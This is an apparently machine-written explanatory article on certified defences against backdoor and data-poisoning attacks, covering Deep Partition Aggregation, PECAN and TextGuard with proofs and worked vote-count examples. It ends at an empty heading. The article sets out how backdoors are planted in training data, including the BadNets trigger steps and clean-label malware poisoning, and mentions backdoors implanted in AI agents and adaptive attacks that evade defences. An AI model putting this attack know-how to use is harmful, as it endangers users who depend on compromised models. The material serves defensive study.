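# Certified defences against backdoor attacks using ensembles trained on separate parts of the data

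## Backdoor attacks and two kinds of defence against them

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data that teach the model to react to a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains the trigger. The risk is greatest for models trained on data from many sources, such as the web, because their developers can rarely check every example.

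Most defences against backdoor attacks are supported by tests against known attacks, while a smaller group is supported by mathematical proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced one family in this smaller group, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. Each planted example reaches only one model, so a limited number of planted examples can change only a limited number of votes.

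### How a backdoor attack works

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The neural network read the digits with 99.5% accuracy before the attack. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images.

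Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to answer "0". The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks some training images of other digits, copies them and adds the bright patch to each copy.
2. The attacker labels the copies "0" and puts them into the training data.
3. The victim trains the classifier on the mixture. It learns the digits from the ordinary images, and from the planted ones it learns that the patch means "0".
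4. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker adds the patch to an image of a 7 and gets the answer "0".

Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different digit that the attacker wanted the network to output. The error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the wanted answer on more than 99.9% of the triggered images. A user who checked the network only on ordinary test images would not have noticed the backdoor. The researchers also planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

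Backdoor attacks can work without false labels. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) describes an attack on malware detectors in which the attacker changes a few features of harmless programs in the training data but leaves their correct label, "harmless", in place. The detector learns to treat those feature values as a sign of harmless software, so the attacker can get malware past it by giving the malware the same values. Such "clean-label" attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but they suit an attacker who can submit files without controlling how others label them.

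### Who controls what

Zhang and colleagues define a setting in which the attacker can change a limited part of the training data and add a trigger to the test input, but cannot control the training process. The defender chooses and runs the learning algorithm.

Some backdoors do not fit this description. Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious contractor who trains the network for the victim, and in some runs they adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor through small changes to the model itself, with no retraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to make a victim's machine run hostile code. A proof about changes to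 the training data covers the datasets but not the checkpoints.

Two related attacks each use only one half of a backdoor attack:

- **Poisoning without a trigger.** The attacker changes the training data but leaves the test input alone. The aim may be to make the classifier misread one particular image of a 7, or to ruin its accuracy across the board. Ordinary monitoring of accuracy usually reveals the second kind.
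- **Evasion.** The attacker leaves the training data alone and alters only the test input, looking for a small change that the existing model gets wrong.

According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A defence proven only against poisoning can therefore fail because its proof assumes an unaltered test input, and one proven only against evasion can fail because its proof assumes clean training data. A proof that covers both must state which alterations of the test input it allows, for instance any change to at most three features. The trigger set contains every altered version of an input that the proof allows. Evasion is then the special case in which the attacker leaves the training data unchanged.

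### The attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of eligible triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted result. For the digit classifier, let *E* be the set of eligible test images *x* with their true digits *y*, let *T*(*x*) be the image with the patch added, and let *f* be the trained classifier. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in E : f(T(x)) = 0\}|}{|E|}$$

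Researchers differ on which inputs belong to *E* and on what counts as success. An invented example shows how much this matters. A test set holds 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. Without the patch, the classifier reads all 100 zeros correctly, and 800 of the other 900 images. With the patch:

- the 100 zeros still come out as "0";
- of the 800 other images it had read correctly, 380 come out as "0", 60 as another wrong digit, and 360 still come out right;
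- of the 100 it had already misread, 70 come out as "0" and 30 as another wrong digit.

One classifier and one patch then give five different rates.

| Images in the denominator | What counts as success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | The answer "0" | 550 / 1,000 | 55.0% |
| Images of digits other than 0 | The answer "0" | 450 / 900 | 50.0% |
| Images of digits other than 0, read correctly without the patch | The answer "0" | 380 / 800 | 47.5% |
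| All images read correctly without the patch | Any error | 440 / 900 | 48.9% |
| All images | An error on an image read correctly without the patch | 440 / 1,000 | 44.0% |

The 55% is misleading because it credits the attacker with 100 zeros that the patch did not affect. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, avoid this by leaving out inputs that already belong to the target class, which gives the 50%. They also treat the rate as something an attacker can lower on purpose to escape detection. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also drops every input that the backdoored model misclassified before the trigger was added, so that ordinary mistakes are not attributed to the attacker. Its formula for attacks with a chosen label gives 47.5% here, and its formula for attacks that aim at any error gives 48.9%. Zhang and colleagues also count any new error but divide by the whole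 test set, which gives the 44%. *BadBone* (2026) keeps the name "attack success rate" for attacks with a chosen label and reports a separate "misclassification rate" for the rest.

On any given set of images from outside the target class, the overall error rate is at least as high as the rate of misclassification as the chosen label, because the chosen label is one of the possible errors. An upper limit on the overall error rate is therefore also an upper limit on the rate for the chosen label.

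The attack success rate is even harder to interpret when a defence abstains on predictions it cannot certify. Zhang and colleagues include abstentions in the denominator but do not count them as successful attacks, so a model that always abstains has an attack success rate of 0%. In their experiments, a defence called FPA, which gives each model part of the pixels instead of part of the training data, abstained on every triggered digit, so its attack success rate and accuracy were both 0%. Their own defence, PECAN, had an attack success rate of 2.19% on a malware detector but abstained on 68.35% of the triggered malware. About 7% of its remaining predictions were wrong. When the researchers did not let it abstain, the attack success rate was 25.47%.

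Whether an abstention does harm depends on how the classifier is used. A malware filter can pass an uncertain file to an analyst, which takes the analyst time, but an attacker who wants to disable the filter may succeed just by making it abstain. Evaluations should therefore report the abstention rate alongside the attack success rate.

The rate is also not zero for a clean model, because any classifier misreads some images and a few of those mistakes will happen to match the attacker's target class. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate this baseline for a simple classifier. They also show that some triggers can push the rate towards 100% without any poisoning, because they move an input directly towards the target class. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor. For example, a high rate for a patch large enough to make a 7 look like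 a 0 would reveal little about the training data.

### What a test shows and what a proof shows

An empirical defence is supported by tests in which researchers poison a dataset, apply the defence and measure the attack success rate. A certified defence comes with a proof that holds for every attack within stated limits on changes to the training data and the test input.

The two kinds of evidence bound the worst case from opposite sides. Let *A* be the set of all attacks within the limits, *a* an attack from that set that someone has tried, and *U* the limit that a proof gives for the same test inputs and the same definition of success. Then

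$$\text{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a' \in A} \text{ASR}(a') \;\le\; U$$

If researchers try five attacks and the best succeeds on 12% of the triggered inputs, the worst-case success rate is at least 12%, but an untried attack could still reach 90%. A proof with a bound of 30% guarantees that no attack within the limits it sets on the attacker succeeds on more than 30% of those inputs. The bound may be loose, meaning that no real attack comes near 30%, and tests help to find that out.

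The gap between the attacks tried and the worst case matters because attackers can read about a defence and design a new attack to get around it. This happened first in research on evasion. NIST recounts how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences with attacks adapted to each.

Backdoor defences have the same weakness. STRIP, for example, looks for inputs on which the model's predictions are unusually steady, but an adapted attack can make predictions on triggered inputs as unsteady as those on ordinary ones, as *TED-LaST* (2025) explains. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a defence that reads traces of the trigger in a model's weights, then tests attacks against it, the last two of which succeed. In one the attacker trains at a different scale, and in the other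 the attacker knows the defender's formula and optimises against it directly.

Many papers leave out this kind of test. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The five attacks the papers used most often all date from 2021 or earlier. The reviewers also re-ran some defences on three image datasets. On ImageNet-1K, the hardest of the three, only one defence brought the attack success rate close to zero while keeping a useful accuracy on clean images.

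This is the main reason researchers turned to certification. Zhang and colleagues argue that empirical defences protect only against specific attacks and that new attacks can bypass them. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) uses a certified method to escape the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Knowing how a certified defence works does not help an attacker who stays within its limits, because the proof already covers every choice that attacker could make. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) makes the same point about evasion, but adds that certified defences rule out adaptive attacks only within their threat models, that is, their assumptions about what the attacker can do.

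### Poisoning budget, certified radius and certified accuracy

Levine and Feizi limit the number of changes to the training data, counting each example that the attacker inserts or deletes as one change. Replacing an example or altering its label counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The count does not depend on what the new examples look like, so it covers false labels, correct labels and any pattern in the image.

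The **poisoning budget** is the largest number of changes the attacker is assumed to make. The defender has to choose it and cannot prove that the choice was right. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues put backdoor patches on 0.2% of the 60,000 MNIST training images, or 120 images. Each altered image counts as two changes, so a defender needs a budget of 240 changes to cover the attack.

The **certified radius** of a prediction is a number of changes to the training data that provably cannot alter that prediction. An image with a certified radius of 9 keeps its prediction after any nine insertions, or after any four replacements. The proof does not cover a tenth change, which may or may not alter the prediction. If the proof also allows a trigger in the test input, the radius holds for every altered version of the image in the trigger set.

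Levine and Feizi point to work from 2017 that used "certified defence" differently, to mean a guarantee about average accuracy that assumes the test data and the clean training data come from similar distributions. A certificate for a single prediction does not need this assumption.

**Certified accuracy** is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as the poisoning budget. Suppose a model classifies four out of five test images correctly, with radii of 0, 3, 8 and 12, and misclassifies the fifth, with a radius of 20. The certified accuracy is 80% with a budget of 0, 40% with a budget of 5 and 20% with a budget of 10. The fifth image never counts, despite its large radius, because its certificate guarantees only that the model's wrong answer will stay the same.

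## The proof for an unchanged test input

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), obtains a certified radius by counting votes. An answer that wins by a larger margin can survive more changes to the training data. Their theorem quantifies this for an attacker who changes the training data but not the test input.

### How the defender builds the ensemble

The defender first chooses the number of parts, *k*. With *k* = 100 and the 60,000 MNIST training images, the procedure is as follows:

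1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, gives each training image a number. Levine and Feizi simply add up the image's pixel values.
2. The remainder after dividing that number by 100 gives the part. An image whose pixels add up to 26,431 goes into part 31.
3. The defender trains one base model on each part, which holds about 600 images.
4. Each base model classifies the test image, and the most common label becomes the ensemble's answer. If two labels tie, the one with the smaller class number wins, so "3" beats "5".

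The parts should be roughly equal in size, so that no base model has to learn from only a few images. A hash whose values spread over a range much wider than *k* usually achieves this.

The proof requires the hash to depend only on the example, and not on its position in the file, the size of the dataset or the other examples. Suppose the defender instead assigned the images in file order, the first to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on. An attacker who inserted one image halfway through the file would push every later image into the next part. All 100 base models would then train on different data, and all 100 votes could change. With a hash of the image alone, the inserted image goes into one part and every other image stays where it was.

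The hash may also use information that the attacker cannot change. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, which consist of nodes and the edges between them. Its hash assigns each edge to a part based on the features of the two nodes it connects. The guarantee depends on how many parts one change can affect. If a change could affect two parts instead of one, the radius would roughly halve.

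The theorem holds even if an attacker can aim poisoned images at a particular base model by adjusting their pixel sums, because it limits how many parts the attacker reaches, not which ones. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, report that some researchers wrongly assumed that attackers could easily do this. Wang and Feizi still prefer a hash that is harder to manipulate, which multiplies each pixel by a random weight, adds up the products and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With two such sums per image, the probability that any two of 1.28 million training images share a hash value is about 10⁻¹⁷.

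### Why training must be repeatable

The proof also requires that a part of the data that the attacker has not changed always produces the same base model. Ordinary neural-network training does not guarantee this, because the result depends on the order of the examples and on random choices during training.

Levine and Feizi remove both sources of variation. They sort the images in each part by pixel value before training and fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Each base model uses the number of its part as its seed, so base model 31 always trains with seed 31. When they gave every base model the same seed, the ensemble was slightly less accurate (95.33% against 95.85% on MNIST with 1,200 parts), possibly because identical random crops led the base models to make the same mistakes.

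Preprocessing can also let an attacker's change to one part of the data affect models trained on other parts. Image classifiers usually rescale pixel values using constants such as the average over the training set. The baseline code that Levine and Feizi adapted calculated these constants from the entire training set, even when the network trained on a small subset. One inserted image would have slightly shifted the inputs of every base model, and the proof would have failed. They corrected this by calculating the constants separately for each part.

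### The theorem and its proof

Let *D* be the clean training set and *D′* any other training set. Write |*D* ⊖ *D′*| for the number of examples that appear in exactly one of the two, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. For a given test input, let *n<sub>j</sub>* be the number of base models trained on *D* that vote for class *j*, and let *c* be the winning class. The term [*j* < *c*] is a correction for ties: it equals 1 if class *j* has a smaller number than *c*, and 0 otherwise. The radius is

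$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{j \neq c}\left(n_j + [j < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The theorem states that if |*D* ⊖ *D′*| ≤ *r*, the ensemble trained on *D′* also answers *c*.

The proof takes four steps. Let *n′<sub>j</sub>* be the votes for class *j* after training on *D′*.

1. The hash sends each example to one part, whatever else the dataset contains. At most *r* parts therefore differ between *D* and *D′*.
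2. Identical parts produce identical base models, which cast identical votes. At most *r* votes therefore differ.
3. The winner loses at most *r* votes, and no rival gains more than *r*. So *n′<sub>c</sub>* ≥ *n<sub>c</sub>* − *r*, and *n′<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *n<sub>j</sub>* + *r* for every rival *j*.
4. Subtracting the second inequality from the first, and then using the definition of *r*, gives

$$n'_c - n'_j \;\ge\; n_c - n_j - 2r \;\ge\; [j < c]$$

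Class *c* therefore still has more votes than every class that would beat it in a tie, and at least as many as every other class, so the ensemble still outputs *c*.

The proof divides by two because the attacker's best move is to make a base model switch its vote from the winner to a rival. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that this narrows the gap between the two classes by two votes. A switch from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the rival, narrows it by only one.

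The proof holds for any type of model and any size of dataset, even if the attacker knows the hash and the seeds.

### An example with 100 base models

Suppose 70 of the 100 base models classify a test image as "3", 20 as "5" and 10 as "8". The runner-up is "5", which is 50 votes behind. A tie would go to "3", so no correction applies and the radius is 50 / 2 = 25 changes. The table shows the most damage an attacker can do by turning votes for "3" into votes for "5".

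| Changes | Votes for "3" | Votes for "5" | Votes for "8" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 | 10 | "3" |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 10 | "3" |
| 25 | 45 | 45 | 10 | "3", by the tie rule |
| 26 | 44 | 46 | 10 | "5" |

If "5" had the 70 votes and "3" had the 20, a tie would go to "3". The radius would then be 49 / 2, rounded down to 24. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) requires the winner to lead by at least 2*r* + 1 votes, a simpler condition that is safe under any fixed tie rule. For a lead of 50 votes, this also gives a radius of 24.

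The radius covers 12 replaced images under either tie rule. Replacing an image can affect two parts, the one that loses the old image and the one that receives the new one. Twelve replacements therefore affect at most 24 parts, while 13 could affect 26.

Even if all 100 base models agreed, the radius could not exceed 50. Larger certificates require more base models, each trained on less data.

### Attacks that alter only labels

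Levine and Feizi also describe a variant for an attacker who can change labels but cannot add, remove or alter images. Because the defender can trust the images, they can safely sort them all and assign them to the parts in turn, which also makes the parts equal in size. A relabelled image stays in its part and can change only one vote. The prediction in the example is therefore guaranteed to stay the same with up to 25 relabelled images, compared with only 12 under the general count, which treats each relabelling as two changes.

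Each base model can also learn visual features from every image in the dataset, as long as it uses only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this raised the base models' average accuracy from 35% to 86% with 250 parts. The general proof does not cover this method, because one inserted image could affect the features behind all 250 votes.

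### The worst-case assumption

The general proof assumes that an attacker who makes a single change to a part fully controls that part's vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the "unit-cost assumption". It is pessimistic, since one bad image among 600 often won't change a base model's vote.

The assumption is useful because the effect of a training example on a neural network is very hard to calculate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method for label changes is practical only for datasets of a few hundred examples. Under this assumption, the defender only has to count votes, and the result is valid for any kind of base model.

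However, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Suppose that every base model in the example needed at least three changes before its vote switched. The attacker would still have to switch 26 votes, but this would now take at least 78 changes. The true radius would therefore be at least 77, while the certified radius would still be 25, because it depends only on the vote counts and these are the same in both cases.

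Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured the difference for attacks on labels. They used base models that are mathematically equivalent to infinitely wide neural networks, for which they could calculate how many label changes each model withstands. On CIFAR-10 with only 10 parts, half of the correctly classified test images kept their label after any 219 label changes, whereas vote counting alone can certify at most 5 changes with 10 base models. With 1,000 parts the 219 fell to 173, and in general the advantage over vote counting disappeared as the number of parts grew. A base model trained on only 50 images can depend heavily on one label, so the pessimistic assumption is closer to the truth. The figures come from models with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits individual examples, and they apply only approximately to networks of ordinary width.

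The theorem also covers the worst case, in which each change lands in a different part whose base model voted for the winner, and switches that vote to the strongest rival. If 26 inserted images landed in parts at random, they would reach on average only about 16 of the 70 base models that voted "3", and "3" would still win. But the proof cannot assume random placement, because an attacker who knows the hash can choose images to control which parts they land in.

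### When the defender has only the poisoned data

The theorem starts from the clean dataset *D*, but a defender who worries about poisoning usually has only *D′*, which may already contain the attacker's changes. The radius is still usable, because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in both directions:

$$|D \ominus D'| = |D' \ominus D|$$

The defender trains the ensemble on *D′* and computes *r* from the resulting votes. If the attacker made at most *r* changes, the clean dataset is within *r* changes of *D′*, so by the theorem an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their defence, PECAN, which builds on DPA.

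Suppose the clean data would have produced the votes 70, 20 and 10, and an attacker inserts ten images that switch ten votes from "3" to "5". The defender sees 60, 30 and 10, and computes a radius of 15. Since the attacker made only ten changes, the certificate guarantees that the clean data would also have given the answer "3". The defender can rely on this without seeing the original votes, as long as the attacker made no more than 15 changes.

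A large radius is not evidence that the training data are clean, because a larger attack could produce one. With 70 changes, an attacker might switch every vote for "3", leaving 90 votes for "5" and 10 for "8". The ensemble would then answer "5" with a radius of 40. This certificate is valid, because no dataset within 40 changes of the poisoned one leads to a different answer, but the clean dataset is 70 changes away.

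### An unchanged answer can be wrong

The theorem guarantees that the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given if trained on the clean data, even if that answer is wrong. If 70 base models trained on clean data mistake a 7 for a "1", while 20 read it correctly and 10 read it as "9", the wrong answer has a radius of 25. The guarantee also does not correct errors that were in the data before the attack, such as images an honest annotator mislabelled.

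The proof also uses the ensemble itself as the standard of comparison, so an ensemble can resist poisoning well and still be much less accurate than one model trained on all the data. Wang and Feizi tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 35.9% for an ensemble of three smaller networks and 18.3% for an ensemble of sixteen.

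The theorem compares two ensembles' answers to the same test input. If that input is an image with a trigger, the theorem guarantees that an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the same answer to that image. Either ensemble might still have answered differently on the original image, without the trigger. Wang and Feizi therefore describe the method as a protection against backdoor attacks only on the assumption that the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

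## Proofs that allow a trigger in the test input

Researchers disagree about whether DPA protects against backdoor attacks. Wang and Feizi say it does, provided the trigger would fail against an ensemble trained on clean data. Zhang and colleagues say it cannot, because it deals with poisoned training data but not a trigger in the test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, agree with Zhang and colleagues and add that changing even one feature of the test input can defeat such a defence.

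### Does plain voting cover backdoors?

With *D* and *D′* again standing for the clean and the poisoned training set, let *x* be an image of a 3 and *x′* the same image with the trigger, and write *g*(*D*, *x*) for the answer that an ensemble trained on *D* gives to *x*. The defender wants the attack to have no effect, which means that *g*(*D′*, *x′*) should equal *g*(*D*, *x*). This follows if both of these equalities hold:

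$$g(D', x') = g(D, x') = g(D, x)$$

DPA proves the left-hand equality if the attacker made no more changes than the certified radius of *x′*. It does not prove the right-hand equality, which is Wang and Feizi's condition.

The radius must also come from the votes on *x′* itself. In the earlier example, the plain image has 70 votes for "3", 20 for "5" and 10 for "8", which gives a radius of 25. Even without poisoning, the trigger may change some base models' votes, so that the triggered image gets 52, 38 and 10. The answer is still "3" and Wang and Feizi's condition holds, but the radius is only 7, so eight changes to the training data could change the answer to "5".

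A defender who has received a triggered image can count the votes on it and get a valid radius. But a defender who wants to know in advance how many predictions will survive an attack does not know the trigger and has only clean test images, whose radii do not apply to triggered images.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows what happens when the condition fails. They poisoned the training data of a malware detector and added triggers to malware files. DPA misclassified about a third of these files, with radii large enough to cover all 1,200 changes to the training data. By the DPA theorem, an ensemble trained on clean data would have given these files the same wrong answers, so the poisoning did not cause the errors. They were either ordinary mistakes or cases in which the trigger worked without a backdoor.

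Both sides are right, but about different guarantees: DPA limits what the poisoning can do, but not what the trigger can do by itself.

### How PECAN works

PECAN, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built on DPA, replaces the assumption about the trigger with a proof. The defender first chooses a trigger set, such as all images that differ from the original in at most three pixels. The procedure is then as follows:

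1. The defender splits the training data and trains the base models as in DPA.
2. Each base model classifies the test image.
3. For each base model, the defender looks for an evasion certificate, which is a proof that the model gives the same answer on every image in the trigger set. A base model without a certificate abstains.
4. The most common label becomes the ensemble's answer. The votes of abstaining base models still count here, but they do not count towards the radius.

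A defender can obtain an evasion certificate by following ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose the trigger may make each pixel lighter or darker by up to 0.1. The defender calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the first layer could take, then does the same for each later layer, up to the scores for the ten digits. If the lowest possible score for "3" is higher than the highest possible score for any other digit, no trigger within this limit can change that model's answer.

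These ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so a base model may abstain even though no trigger in the set could fool it. This makes the certified radius smaller but still valid. More exact methods can take far longer. One took Zhang and colleagues 42 minutes to certify a single small photograph for 100 networks. They mostly used a faster method, CROWN-IBP, and also trained the base models with it to make certificates easier to obtain.

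For patches on images, PECAN uses PatchGuard++, which has a threshold that affects how often base models abstain. The backdoor test on MNIST uses a threshold that makes PECAN identical to DPA, so the results include no additional protection against the trigger.

### The radius and its proof

Let *c* be the ensemble's answer, *m<sub>j</sub>* the number of certified votes for class *j*, and *a* the number of abstaining base models. The term [*j* < *c*] is the same correction for ties as in DPA. The certified radius is

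$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{m_c - \max_{j \neq c}\left(m_j + [j < c]\right) - a}{2} \right\rfloor$$

If the numerator is negative, there is no certificate. A radius of 0 means that no trigger in the set can change the answer if the training data are clean, but a single change to the data might make an attack possible.

The theorem covers every training set *D′* within *r* changes of *D* and every image *x′* in the trigger set of *x*. For all of them, *g*(*D′*, *x′*) = *g*(*D*, *x*). The proof divides the base models according to what the attacker can do to them:

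1. The trigger might change the vote of any abstaining base model. In the worst case, all *a* of these votes go to the same rival.
2. The attacker's changes reach at most *r* parts of the training data. An evasion certificate applies only to the model for which the defender computed it, so it is worthless once that model's training data change. In the worst case, *r* certified votes also switch from the winner to the rival.
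3. Every other base model has a certificate and unchanged training data. It is therefore the same model as before, and gives the same answer to *x′* as to *x*.

The winner keeps at least *m<sub>c</sub>* − *r* votes, and each rival *j* ends up with at most *m<sub>j</sub>* + *r* + *a*. If *n′<sub>j</sub>* is the number of votes for class *j* after the attack, then

$$n'_c - n'_j \;\ge\; m_c - m_j - a - 2r \;\ge\; [j < c]$$

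for every rival *j*, so the ensemble still answers *c*. If no base model abstains, the radius is the same as in DPA.

A defender can calculate this radius before any attack because it comes from the clean image and covers every trigger in the set.

### An error in the published formula

The formula above takes the maximum over every rival label. Zhang and colleagues published a slightly different version, which can give a radius that is too large. They choose the runner-up by counting all votes, but subtract only its certified votes. In their proof, they then assume that no other label would be a better target for the attacker, which is false if a third label has fewer votes in total than the runner-up but more certified votes.

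Suppose the votes are again 70 for "3", 20 for "5" and 10 for "8". Of these, 60 votes for "3", 2 for "5" and 10 for "8" are certified, and the other 28 base models abstain. The published formula uses the runner-up, "5", and gives a radius of (60 − 2 − 28) / 2 = 15. But an attacker who aims for "8" can win with 12 changes to the training data. If the trigger turns all 28 uncertified votes into votes for "8", and the 12 changes turn 12 votes for "3" into votes for "8", then "8" wins by 50 votes to 48. The correct radius is (60 − 10 − 28) / 2 = 11.

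Taking the maximum over all rivals corrects the error and takes almost no extra computation. The error cannot occur with only two classes, as in malware detection. With more classes, it affects only test inputs on which a label other than the runner-up has the most certified votes among the rivals.

### What abstentions cost

Now suppose that 60 of the 70 votes for "3" are certified, along with 15 of the 20 for "5" and 7 of the 10 for "8". The other 18 base models abstain. The radius is (60 − 15 − 18) / 2 = 13.5, which rounds down to 13. DPA gave a radius of 25 for the same votes, but that guarantee doesn't cover a trigger in the test input.

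| Situation | Votes for "3" | Votes for "5" | Votes for "8" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70 | 20 | 10 | "3" |
| Worst trigger, clean training data | 60 | 33 | 7 | "3" |
| Worst trigger and 13 changes | 47 | 46 | 7 | "3" |
| Worst trigger and 14 changes | 46 | 47 | 7 | "5" |

The cost of an abstention depends on how the base model voted:

- An abstaining model that voted "3" reduces the radius by one, as much as a change to the training data, because its vote could move from the winner to the strongest rival.
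- An abstaining model that voted "8" reduces the radius by a half, because its vote could also move to "5".
- An abstaining model that voted "5" costs nothing, because DPA already counts its vote for the strongest rival.

The ten, three and five abstentions of these kinds together reduce the radius by 11.5, from 25 to 13.5 before rounding.

A larger trigger set protects against more triggers but makes evasion certificates harder to obtain. More base models then abstain, and the certified radius shrinks. The defender therefore has to balance the size of the trigger covered against the number of poisoned examples tolerated.

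### When both the data and the input may be poisoned

PECAN's radius, like DPA's, remains valid when the defender has only the poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds even if the test image already carries the trigger. The defender computes the radius *r* from the poisoned data *D′* and the test image *x′*. If the attacker made at most *r* changes to the training data and used a trigger from the set, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same answer to the original image.

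The argument is the same as for DPA, except that the trigger set must also be symmetric, meaning that if the attacker can turn *x* into *x′*, the set around *x′* must include *x*. A set that allows changes to any three pixels is symmetric, because changing the same pixels back restores the original. If the attacker can only add words to a text, the defender would need a set that also allows deletions, because adding more words cannot restore the original.

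Suppose a poisoned base model has learned to label images with a certain patch as "0", and it receives a 7 with that patch. It outputs "0", but would output "7" without the patch. The image without the patch belongs to the trigger set, so the model's output varies across the set. No valid evasion certificate can exist, so the base model abstains. The defender does not need to find the patch or know that it is the trigger.

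An attack within the limits can still change the ensemble's answer. If it does, the radius of the wrong answer must be smaller than the number of changes the attacker made, because otherwise the theorem would guarantee that the answer had stayed the same. A defender whose poisoning budget is at least as large as the number of changes will therefore abstain.

### TextGuard: dividing words instead of texts

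PECAN limits the number of training examples that the attacker can change. An attacker who inserts a trigger word into a tenth of all training texts is likely to reach nearly every part of the data. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, allow for this by dividing the words of each text into groups, instead of dividing the texts:

1. A hash function assigns each word to one of *m* groups. The same word goes into the same group wherever it appears.
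2. The defender splits every training text into *m* fragments, one for each group. Each fragment keeps the label of the full text.
3. The defender sorts the words in each fragment into a fixed order, such as the order of a vocabulary list.
4. The defender trains one base model on the fragments from each group.
5. The defender splits a test text in the same way, gives each fragment to the base model for its group, and takes a majority vote.

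Suppose the trigger is the word "actually", which the hash assigns to group 2. The attacker may insert it into thousands of film reviews, but only base model 2 trains on it. When the attacker adds "actually" to a new review, only base model 2 receives it. The other base models have the same training data and test fragments as they would without the trigger, so their votes do not change.

Sorting the words protects against attacks that use sentence structure as a trigger, for example by rewriting reviews to begin with "When it comes to this film". Sorting removes the original word order, so the attack can influence the base models only through the words it inserts.

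A trigger of *t* different words reaches at most *t* groups, and these are the same groups in training and testing, so it can change at most *t* votes. The answer stays the same if *t* is no larger than the radius the DPA formula gives for the ensemble's votes. If eight of nine base models classify a review as positive and one classifies it as negative, the lead is seven votes, so no trigger of up to three words can change the answer. This holds even if the attacker repeats the words or places them anywhere in the text. The trigger also reaches the same groups in every test text, and Pei and colleagues use this to derive a stronger joint certificate for a whole test set.

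Longer triggers require more groups. To cover a trigger sentence with five different words, the defender needs at least ten groups, even if every base model agrees. Texts in SST-2, a collection of film reviews, average about 19 words, so with ten groups each base model would see about two words of a typical review.

### What TextGuard assumes about labels

The attacker may insert trigger words into any number of training texts, but the theorem does not cover the effect of false labels. Every fragment of a text carries the text's label, so a single false label reaches all the base models. Pei and colleagues therefore compare the poisoned training set with a version that has the same labels but no trigger. This version includes any false labels, so it matches the original clean dataset only if the attacker does not change any labels.

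The theorem thus guarantees that the trigger has no effect beyond the damage done by the false labels, but that damage can be considerable. On a dataset of toxic and ordinary messages, with seven groups and no trigger, TextGuard's accuracy was 83% with the original labels. It fell to 39% after Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the training texts. They chose these texts at random, whereas an attacker could choose the ones that do the most damage. Their certified accuracies for attacks with false labels are therefore not guaranteed for every choice of texts.

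The theorem also does not cover adding or deleting whole training texts, since a new text can contribute a fragment to every group.

Pei and colleagues also designed a more accurate variant, in which each base model receives the whole test text in its original order. A trigger in that text then reaches every base model, so the proof no longer applies. They used this variant for their main comparison with other defences against real attacks.

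Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding the Gate*, adapt TextGuard to concept bottleneck models, which describe an image using readable concepts, such as "olive eyes", and then classify it from that description. Their defence groups concepts with similar names and trains a base model on each group, so that a trigger made up of a few concepts reaches only a few models. The attack they consider also relabels training examples so, as with TextGuard, a guarantee of this kind can hold only relative to a dataset that already contains the false labels.

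### Feature partition aggregation

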